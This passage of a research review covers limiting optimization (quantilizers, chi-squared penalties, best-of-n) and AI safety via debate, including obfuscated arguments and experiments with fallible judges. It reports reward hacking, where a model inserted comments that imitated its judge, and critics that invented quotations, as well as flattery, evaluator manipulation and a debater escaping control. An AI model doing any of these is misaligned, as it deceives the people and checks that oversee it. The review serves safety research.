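It averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it gives a much larger penalty to rare answers that become much more likely. The table compares the highest corruption risks allowed by limits that match a quantilizer with $q = 1/100$.

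| Limit | Risk if ε is 1 in a million | Risk if ε is 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer at most 100 times as likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% | 18% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee about true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the reference policy. Let $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ be the gains in true and proxy reward over the reference policy, each in standard deviations. Then

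$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta\tilde R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For a quantilizer, $\chi^2$ is $1/q - 1$. If proxy scores follow a bell curve and $r$ is 0.9, choosing from the top fifth guarantees a gain of about 0.59 standard deviations, but choosing from the top hundredth guarantees none because the subtracted term outgrows the proxy gain. So even a fairly good score justifies only mild selection unless the designers know more about its errors.

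For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the share of time a policy spends in each state, as Kosoy's quantilal policies do. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy but led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing differences in time spent improved on the reference policy, but penalizing differences in actions did not. In a language-model experiment that used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true reward, the reference model scored 16.37, and unrestricted training lowered the score to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty scored 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty scored 16.94, a gap smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Both scores also use the best penalty strength tried, which the researchers could identify only because they could measure the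 stand-in.

### What happens as selection gets stronger

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance on a better one, in training and in best-of-n sampling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case in legal reasoning. A model trained on a proxy that favoured surface features, such as citations, legal jargon and length, gained about 1.1 units of proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward. Its answers grew by about 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. Such extra length in an annotation could also make the system more persuasive.

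Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why performance falls. Drawing more samples makes a good answer more likely to appear, which reduces one part of the regret bound. But it also gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer it overrates, and this part grows as

$$\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers. If that error is 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, this term is about 0.1 for 100 samples and reaches 1, the whole scale, for 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this order do occur in some cases.

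Their alternative applies a chi-squared penalty when the model answers. It discards answers that score below a cut-off and accepts the others with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. This is close to a quantilizer with a gradual cut-off. With scores from 0 to 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely as it was before selection, and drawing more samples doesn't raise this limit.

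Both methods were tested on school mathematics problems with 8,192 samples per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the capped method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the capped method 12.4%. The cap therefore made the most difference when the reward model was poor, and only slightly reduced the gain when it was good.

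Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as $n$ grows, the average true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They offer an algorithm that finds the best $n$ and also test soft best-of-n, which picks among the $n$ drafts at random but favours those with higher scores. In one test, they reversed the reward model's judgment on its top 5% of answers. From about $n = 50$, a well-tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Both the algorithm and the tuning require samples of the true reward.

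*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward score that is small for answers typical of the reference model and large for unusual ones. This should help against strange text that fools a reward model, but it may miss manipulation that looks typical, such as a frightening question that reads like an ordinary sales pitch.

### When the score comes from a person who can be manipulated

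Most of these results assume that the reward model's errors are fixed and that someone can measure the true reward. Both assumptions fail if the reward model predicts a person's approval and the language model's answers can influence that person.

The positive result of Kwa and colleagues requires errors to be independent of utility, and errors caused by manipulation are unlikely to be. Even errors that average to zero at every level of utility can make selection useless. In one of their examples, only answers of middling utility have errors, so those answers get all the extremely high scores, and selecting more strongly for high scores brings no gain in utility. The errors in the woman's answers could follow this pattern if she resists pressure on decisions with obvious stakes but is easy to sway on the rest. The highest scores would then go to persuasive questions about things that hardly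 matter.

Manipulation also hides when a developer should stop optimizing. A mathematics benchmark shows when accuracy starts to fall, but the woman's approval may keep rising while her judgment gets worse, as happened with evaluators in experiments by Wen and colleagues. If the developer later trains the reward model on her ratings of the selected answers, her corrupted judgments can affect the score used for the next selection.

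The cap of $n\varepsilon$ still applies, because it holds for any score. It requires only that $\varepsilon$ describes the woman as she is now. If earlier answers have raised $\varepsilon$, the designers would have to lower $n$ to keep the same bound.

### When the reference model already flatters

Finished chatbots often make poor reference models because they have already been trained on human approval. The original model in the Reddit experiment sided with about a third of the at-fault posters. Suppose that, for each of these posters, a third of the model's drafts side with the poster and the reward model prefers those drafts. Best-of-4 would then pick a flattering draft about 80% of the time, and best-of-10 about 98% of the time. With ε at a third, the bound $n\varepsilon$ reaches 1 at $n = 3$, so it guarantees nothing from there on. A divergence penalty hardly helps either, since moving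 from flattery a third of the time to constant flattery adds only 1.1 nats of divergence.

A penalty for diverging from the reference model can even preserve flattery. If the reference model flatters half the time, a model that learns to do so only 5% of the time incurs a penalty of about 0.5 nats for becoming more honest. Repeated training can also compound the selection. If developers train a model to imitate best-of-100 answers and use it as the next reference model, a second round of best-of-100 can make an answer up to 10,000 times as likely as it was originally. Designers would therefore have to measure both ε and the total selection against a model from before the approval training. Even an untuned model is not automatically safe, since it also imitates flatterers and salespeople.

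### The cost of limiting optimization

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization restricts an agent's planning and execution across the board, and that the safety benefits are unlikely to justify this. It calls for more experiments on whether versions with smaller drawbacks can keep those benefits. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training with a short planning horizon, objects to divergence penalties on different grounds, arguing that distance from a safe policy need not be related to risk and that the right penalty is hard to find. For quantilization, it identifies the main difficulty as deciding what counts as good enough.

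The loss depends on how often the reference model already produces what the designers need. If 1 in 100 questions is useful, a system with a cap of a few hundred loses almost nothing. If a brilliant structural design appears once in a billion drafts, a system with a cap of 100 finds it at most once in 10 million attempts. Google DeepMind's argument is therefore strong for an agent that has to outperform people at hard problems, and much weaker for an assistant that chooses what to ask or how to explain it.

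Commercial pressure could still lead developers to loosen the limit. Demski and Garrabrant warn that quantilization gives them a setting that seems to improve performance as they adjust it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the earlier example of an assistant comparing drafts, the risk reached about 10% with 10,000 drafts. With 100 drafts it would be only about 0.1%, so a test of 100 answers would probably reveal nothing. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the limit when it improves itself or builds other agents.

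Designers could limit optimization, and accept the resulting loss in performance, only where the score depends on a person's approval. For example, an assistant helping a woman renovate her house could search without restriction for a cheaper beam if an independent calculation checks that the beam will hold. It would use mild selection to choose its questions about the old staircase, because no calculation can check whether her answers still reflect her values.

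## Debate as a check on misleading explanations

Limiting optimization protects the user only from rare outputs. But misleading explanations may be common, since evaluators in experiments by Wen and colleagues often accepted wrong outputs even before the model was trained on approval. The user therefore needs a way to tell faithful annotations from unfaithful ones. In a debate, a second AI system helps her by attacking the first one's explanation.

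### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. It has five rules:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
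5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, tell a judge where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she loses. She also loses if she switches to Hawaii, because that concedes that Bali was better than Alaska. The debate never covers beaches, prices or the weather in February because it follows one line of argument to a point the judge can decide. If both debaters are strong, their choice of this line is evidence that the others would not have changed the result.

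The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because the opponent needs to expose only one part of a false story that the liar has to defend in full. If the claim is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and training them to win also trains them to be honest. A developer could then use the trained system's answers without running a debate each time. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

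The zero-sum rule prevents the debaters from cooperating. Designers have no independent measure of honesty, so if they tried to reward both debaters for being honest, the two could agree on a consistent lie and share the reward. The debaters must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Designers can arrange this by having one model play both sides.

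Training may not find the honest strategy even if it is the best one. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training is also difficult because the number of possible statements is enormous. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that a debater can still learn efficiently if it can compute its best reply to the opponent's past play after adding random noise to the payoffs. Without the noise, no efficient method works in general.

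### What a second debater adds

A single adviser can settle any question whose answer has a proof that the judge can check. If a homeowner asks whether any wiring plan meets the building code for under 10,000 dollars, the adviser can show her one. But if she asks whether a plan is the cheapest possible, showing her the plan isn't enough, because she would have to rule out all the others. With a second debater, she doesn't have to, because the opponent can win by showing her a cheaper plan if one exists. If a strong opponent doesn't show her one, that is evidence that there is none.

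Each further exchange extends the range of questions in the same way. Irving and colleagues formalize this by modeling the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. One adviser can then convince the judge of the answers to problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Two debaters who play perfectly can settle every problem in PSPACE if the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time, and most researchers believe it is far larger than NP.

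For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below $2^{30}$, which is about a billion. Alice gives a total and says how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge, who has done one subtraction per round, then tests whether that number is prime. Alice can win against a perfect opponent only if her first total was correct.

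A single adviser that answers a judge's randomly chosen questions can also prove anything in PSPACE, so a second debater isn't always necessary. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this classic result requires a mathematically exact question. It fails when the answer depends on human judgments that the protocol can only look up, as in value learning, whereas competition between debaters still works in that case.

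These theorems assume unlimited computing power, perfect play and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. Irving and colleagues present them only as analogies.

### A debate over one annotation

Kosoy proposes using debate to check the annotations in Dialogic Reinforcement Learning. The assistant writes one text arguing that its plain-language annotation matches the formal question, and another arguing that it doesn't. The user reads both and accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, and answers the question only if they accept it.

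Suppose the annotation reads, "Would you pay 300 dollars a year to lower your yearly risk of a serious fire from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000?" As before, a yes means that avoiding one fire is worth at least 150,000 dollars to her. But the formal question includes 20 years of payments and only 10 years of working sprinklers, so a yes to it means she would pay 6,000 dollars to remove 0.02 expected fires, or 300,000 dollars per fire. Her earlier answers imply a lower figure, so if she says yes to the annotation, the assistant will record a value she doesn't hold.

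A successful refutation gives a case in which the two versions differ and shows her where to look. For example, the refuting side might argue that in year 11 she would still be paying although the sprinklers would no longer work, and point to the number 20 beside the payment and the number 10 beside the protection. She can check this without understanding the rest of the formal question, provided she knows what those two entries stand for. If the defending side replies that another line renews the sprinklers after ten years, she only has to look at that line. If the refuting side only claims that the question is biased or that insurers can't be trusted, it hasn't given a case in which the two versions differ, and she should give the claim no weight.

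Unlike this arrangement, the original game by Irving and colleagues lets both debaters defend the same answer, so that neither has to lie. If the second text must always attack the annotation, the assistant is rewarded for persuading her to reject it even when it is faithful. One wrongful rejection does limited damage, since the assistant can try again, but many would make the interview useless. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano have debaters argue over which answer is better instead of whether a claim is true. If the interview used this approach, each side would propose an annotation, and the opponent of a good one could propose the same text.

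They also found a remedy for arguments that consist of true statements but leave a false impression. Each round includes an additional question about whether the statements made so far support the answer. An opponent could use it to object that a photograph of a burnt nursery makes a risk of 3 in 1,000 feel much larger. The objection helps only if the woman can correct for the photograph's effect once someone has pointed it out.

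### Arguments as selective evidence

Kosoy tentatively suggests justifying debate by treating each argument as a piece of evidence, so that a biased argument would be like a biased selection of evidence. Economists have studied this problem, and their results help explain when a second side is useful.

Suppose the woman can test an annotation on ten everyday cases, in each of which it either agrees or disagrees with the formal question. A good annotation agrees in each case with a probability of 90%, and a poor one with a probability of 60%. She initially considers both equally likely. The defender may show her up to three cases and picks three in which the two versions agree. If she treats these as a random sample, each agreement is 1.5 times as likely with a good annotation as with a poor one, so her confidence that the annotation is good rises to 77%. But almost any annotation, good or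 poor, agrees in at least three of the ten cases. If she allows for this, her confidence stays at about 50%.

An opponent can now also show her up to three cases. The table shows how confident she is that the annotation is good, first for a poor annotation with four disagreements and then for a good one with one disagreement.

| Annotation | What she sees | Confidence at face value | Confidence allowing for selection | Confidence if she saw all ten |
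|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Defender's three cases | 77% | 50% | 4% |
| Poor | Both sides' cases | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Good | Defender's three cases | 77% | 50% | 91% |
| Good | Both sides' cases | 46% | 91% | 91% |

The opponent exposes the poor annotation to her even if she takes everything at face value. For the good annotation, the opponent may show up to three disagreements but can find only one. Taken at face value, this one case still lowers her confidence to 46%. But if she knows the opponent would have shown more disagreements had there been any, she can infer that the other nine cases agree, and she reaches the same conclusion as if she had seen all ten.

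*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyzes persuaders who can withhold facts but can't invent them. A judge who knows what a persuader wants and which facts he could reveal may not need competition, because she can assume the worst about anything he leaves out, and he then has to reveal everything. In the example, if the defender could show as many of the ten cases as he liked and showed only six, the judge would conclude that the other four were bad. But she would have to know which cases exist, and someone who can't read the formal question may not. The paper shows that competition between persuaders with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or remove the need for such knowledge. Competition alone isn't generally enough, since persuaders who all prefer the same misleading impression will withhold the same facts.

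Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, add that competition between persuaders is certain not to reduce the information a judge receives only if each persuader can add any further evidence to what the others have provided.

In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters could not always show the evidence needed to refute a lie. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six bright pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater first committed to different digits and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. However, the debaters could not reveal dark pixels, and many of the successful lies involved passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. To refute a false 8, the honest debater would have needed to show a dark spot where an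 8 has a stroke.

Selective evidence works on annotations only if the woman can verify each case herself, knows roughly how strongly a disagreement counts against an annotation, and knows that the opponent searched competently and was free to show what it found. The first condition excludes much of ordinary persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Debaters who make unverifiable claims can invent evidence instead of selecting it.

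### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and fixed several problems. One was that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They solved this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that such an argument has a flaw, but neither knows where it is.

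Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. An honest debater can run a fast test showing that it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Splitting the range further leads to the same difficulty. Both debaters know the argument is wrong, but the honest one can't win by pointing to the mistake.

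Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they believe a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they studied. The debater picks a substantial subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and argues that the subclaim supports the answer. Repeating this many times produces an argument with a plausible structure and false steps in unknown places.

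Suppose an annotation depends on 1,000 definitions and one of them is wrong. An opponent who picks a definition at random exposes the flaw one time in 1,000 and otherwise appears to have attacked a sound explanation. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because a dishonest debater can also claim that a correct annotation must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many flaws.

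### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscation by requiring the complete argument in advance. One debater writes out every step in enough detail that a patient person could check them all. The other names one step as false, and the judge checks only that step, even when judging a 10,000-step argument about an annotation. If the step is sound, the debater who objected to it loses.

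In a "doubly efficient" debate, the amount the judge must check doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and the honest debater needs little more effort than it takes to carry out the argument itself. Both hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judges who disagree. In their example, a debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning states a 75% probability that a person would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If the opponent objects, several people assess the study, and the debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of assessments grows with the square of $K$, a constant that measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the conclusion. An argument ten times as sensitive to those changes can therefore require 100 times as many assessments.

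The method fails if the argument is too long to write out in a form that people can check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this can happen even when an AI system's own reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to summarize the argument and expand only the disputed parts, which again allows obfuscation.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two sides different jobs. The prover defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. The estimator only states how likely the subclaims are to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low.

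The prover splits the chosen subclaim again, and the estimator gives new probabilities. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim than the estimator gave before, the prover wins points if it predicted the direction of the change and loses points if it predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the new estimates. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover that loses points because of false estimates can more than recover them when later estimates or the human judgment contradict the earlier ones.

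Suppose an annotation depends on ten definitions, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. In the older game, the honest opponent would have to choose one and would usually lose. In the newer game, the estimator can say that the annotation is unfaithful and that each definition has a 90% chance of being right. The prover might then pick one and claim that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 points if the definition is right, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points if it is wrong. Its average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw doesn't help it.

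Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's gains down in this way with limited additional computation. That computation grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per step, so each step has to split a claim into only a few subclaims. Nobody could run the proof's procedure for constructing the estimator, because it requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find it.

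Honest provers face a new restriction, called stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, and the errors may be correlated in any way. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most

$$\rho\,\delta.$$

If a literature review concludes that a drug works because two thirds of the studies found that it does, $\rho$ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study causes at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. But if an argument depends on all 50 of its steps being right, $\rho$ is 50, and a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion. An estimator can defeat such an argument with small doubts that are hard to challenge individually, even if the argument is correct.

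The protocol therefore rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false. This keeps obfuscated arguments from winning, but it doesn't solve the original problem of telling them apart from equally fragile correct arguments. Annotations of long formal questions may often be fragile, since one wrong number doubled the value the assistant recorded for the woman. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with software-checked proofs and use the protocol for less precise claims. In an annotation, software could compare the numbers in the two versions, and the debaters could argue over whether "serious fire" means the same thing in both.

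The main theorem changed in July 2026, when a revision of the paper corrected an error caused by the definition of stability. The original definition used conditional probabilities, while the corrected one limits the overall error probability of each subclaim. The revised theorem still requires its conditions to hold on nearly every question. For an argument split three levels deep with $\rho = 4$, it guarantees at least 95% correct answers only if the prover finds a stable argument on all but at most about 1 in 25,600 questions, and knows the answers to its own subclaims on all but at most the same fraction. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the annotation on any particular question could still be misleading.

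### Arguments that corrupt the judge

All these theorems treat the judge's verdict as the output of a fixed rule. They describe what happens when a debater makes a false statement that the judge can detect with help. They don't cover statements that change how she judges, and can't easily be extended to them, because the protocols use her judgment as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether doubly-efficient debate can tolerate a judge who answers a small share of questions wrongly. A positive answer would help with the judge's systematic errors, but errors that the debate itself causes are harder to handle, because the debaters choose what she reads.

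The zero-sum rule gives no protection here. If a statement exists that makes the woman agree with whoever made it, the debater that finds it first wins. The honest debater has the same incentive to use it as the dishonest one. An opponent can correct a false statement while the woman is still able to weigh the correction, but if a statement has already impaired her judgment, the correction may come too late. A debate that reaches the right verdict can still harm her. If the defender of a faithful annotation wins by frightening her, she will correctly accept the annotation and then give an answer that no longer reflects her values.

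Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to take control of a person's mind, so they recommend keeping statements short enough that an attack would need many of them. The opponent could then win by pointing out the attack while it is under way. They add that developers might notice early successful attacks, for example if one debater started to win every time it spoke first, but that this would not help if the first one let the system escape control. Weaker forms of corruption, such as fear or fatigue, may need only a sentence or a picture and leave no such pattern.

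Debate also involves more searching for statements that sway the judge. If each debater drafts 1,000 statements before every turn and uses the one most likely to win, a debate of ten statements involves 10,000 drafts. In the earlier example, an assistant that compared 10,000 drafts had a 10% chance of choosing one that makes the woman approve of anything. Quantilizing the statements would limit this risk, as it does for questions.

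The same limit can weaken an honest opponent. If only one draft in 10,000 names the flaw in an annotation, an opponent that picks from the top hundredth will name it at most 1% of the time. Misleading defences may be much more common, so applying the limit equally to both sides could favour the liar. Designers could avoid this by separating the search for flaws from the choice of words. A program could search without restriction for a case where the annotation and the formal question disagree, such as year 11 of the sprinkler contract, because a calculation can confirm the disagreement without involving the woman. The opponent would then quantilize only over ways of explaining that case to her.

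## Experiments on debate with fallible judges

Human judges lose track of arguments, trust a confident tone and start with their own opinions, unlike the ideal judges in the theorems about debate. AI judges have similar weaknesses. Experiments since 2022 suggest that debate can make such judges more accurate, mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what they say. In other experiments, debate made no difference or misled the judge.

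### Debates about a text

The first experiments used multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage then saw both. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, but nobody could reply to a false argument. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), therefore added counter-arguments by professional writers. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their side, and a larger one if that side was wrong.

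Sixteen judges had up to five minutes per question and could scan the passage. They always saw the excerpts that the writers had picked out, but only sometimes saw the arguments. With excerpts alone, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments added, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. The excerpts had raised accuracy in the earlier experiment, so judges seem to have benefited from the evidence but not from the arguments. If this carries over to annotations, an opponent may help the woman more by showing her the two conflicting numbers in the formal question than by arguing about them.

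Later experiments hid the passage from the judge and had better results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Michael and co-authors in which judges were more accurate with two debaters than with one adviser. The benefit appeared with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and co-authors found a similar benefit with AI debaters, and selecting those debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. Arnesen and co-authors also raised judges' accuracy that year by training a model to win debates against itself.

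These gains may come mostly from retrieving evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. The woman is somewhere in between, since she can look at the formal question but can't read most of it.

### Consultancy as a comparison

The single adviser in these comparisons, called a consultant, is a person or model that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge can usually ask questions. This setup, called consultancy, resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In the renovation interview, the assistant would defend its annotation and nobody would challenge it.

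Consultants have misled human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 experiment happened because a human consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a comparison of AI consultants in which judges agreed more often with stronger ones and so became less accurate.

But consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. The consultant argues for the correct answer exactly half the time, so a judge who always believes it is right half the time, and a very persuasive consultant pushes accuracy towards 50%. Elasky and colleagues add that a model is an artificially weak adviser when it has to defend an answer it would not endorse. In better comparisons, the consultant chooses its own answer, two consultants argue without replying to each other, or the judge answers alone.

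In 2024, Zachary Kenton and co-authors had weak AI models judge strong ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate generally beat consultancy. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat the judge's own unaided answers. Carro and colleagues summarize the results as showing that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker.

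A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* found that human judges knew things the models didn't, which had probably contributed to some early positive results for simple oversight methods. This advantage shrinks as models improve. Part of it remains in value learning, because the woman knows things about her own life that the assistant doesn't, but that knowledge doesn't help her read the formal question.

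### Judges who start with false beliefs

Two recent experiments measured judges' opinions before and after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people about factual claims related to COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic airliners, and chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. This study had 507 participants across five conditions.

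| Experiment and judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, judges with mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

A single consultant did the most damage when it contradicted judges who were mostly right. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their initial opinion. An assistant that defends a bad annotation could likewise talk the woman out of a correct suspicion.

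Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but the judges remained unreliable. Guessing between two statements gives 50%, so 57.6% is a weak result, and the judges in that group also started lower than those who saw a consultant. Confidence helped identify the better verdicts. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had seen a debate and found that 61.3% were right. Of the 27.6% who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. A value learner could accept an annotation only when the user is this confident, but it would then have to discard most annotations. Confidence is a poor guide after consultancy, because it rose in both experiments without a matching rise in accuracy.

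### When a critic helps an AI judge

Developers can't ask people to judge millions of training examples, so they usually use another AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the models had probably learned the correct facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information.

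Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. They used five pairs, each with a debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to mistakes about correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

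The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs where the critic did not help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less often after hearing from it. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule. It suggests that an opponent helps the woman only if it is better than she is at finding mismatches and she looks up year 11 of the sprinkler contract herself. One critique may be enough, since removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

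AI judges may also reward different things than people do. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) had professional annotators and four AI models assess 51 informal debates. The models picked the second speaker, always an AI system, as the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the annotators. But the annotators often disagreed with one another about who had won, so on everyday topics "winning" may be too vague to serve as a training signal.

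### Training debaters against a weak judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, so it matters what debaters learn when rewarded for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned.) A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, judged whether each solution was correct. In one condition, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, the trained model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution.

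Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The stability is more important than the two extra points, because a developer who relies on a person's approval can't tell when to stop training.

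The protection depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. The researchers think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations in capital letters, and the judge readily believed it. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, although the solver also resorted to capitals and accusations. In one version, the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training made it attack them anyway. In another test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the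 truth, whichever side that was. This critic learned only slowly, even though it could learn to recognize correct solutions.

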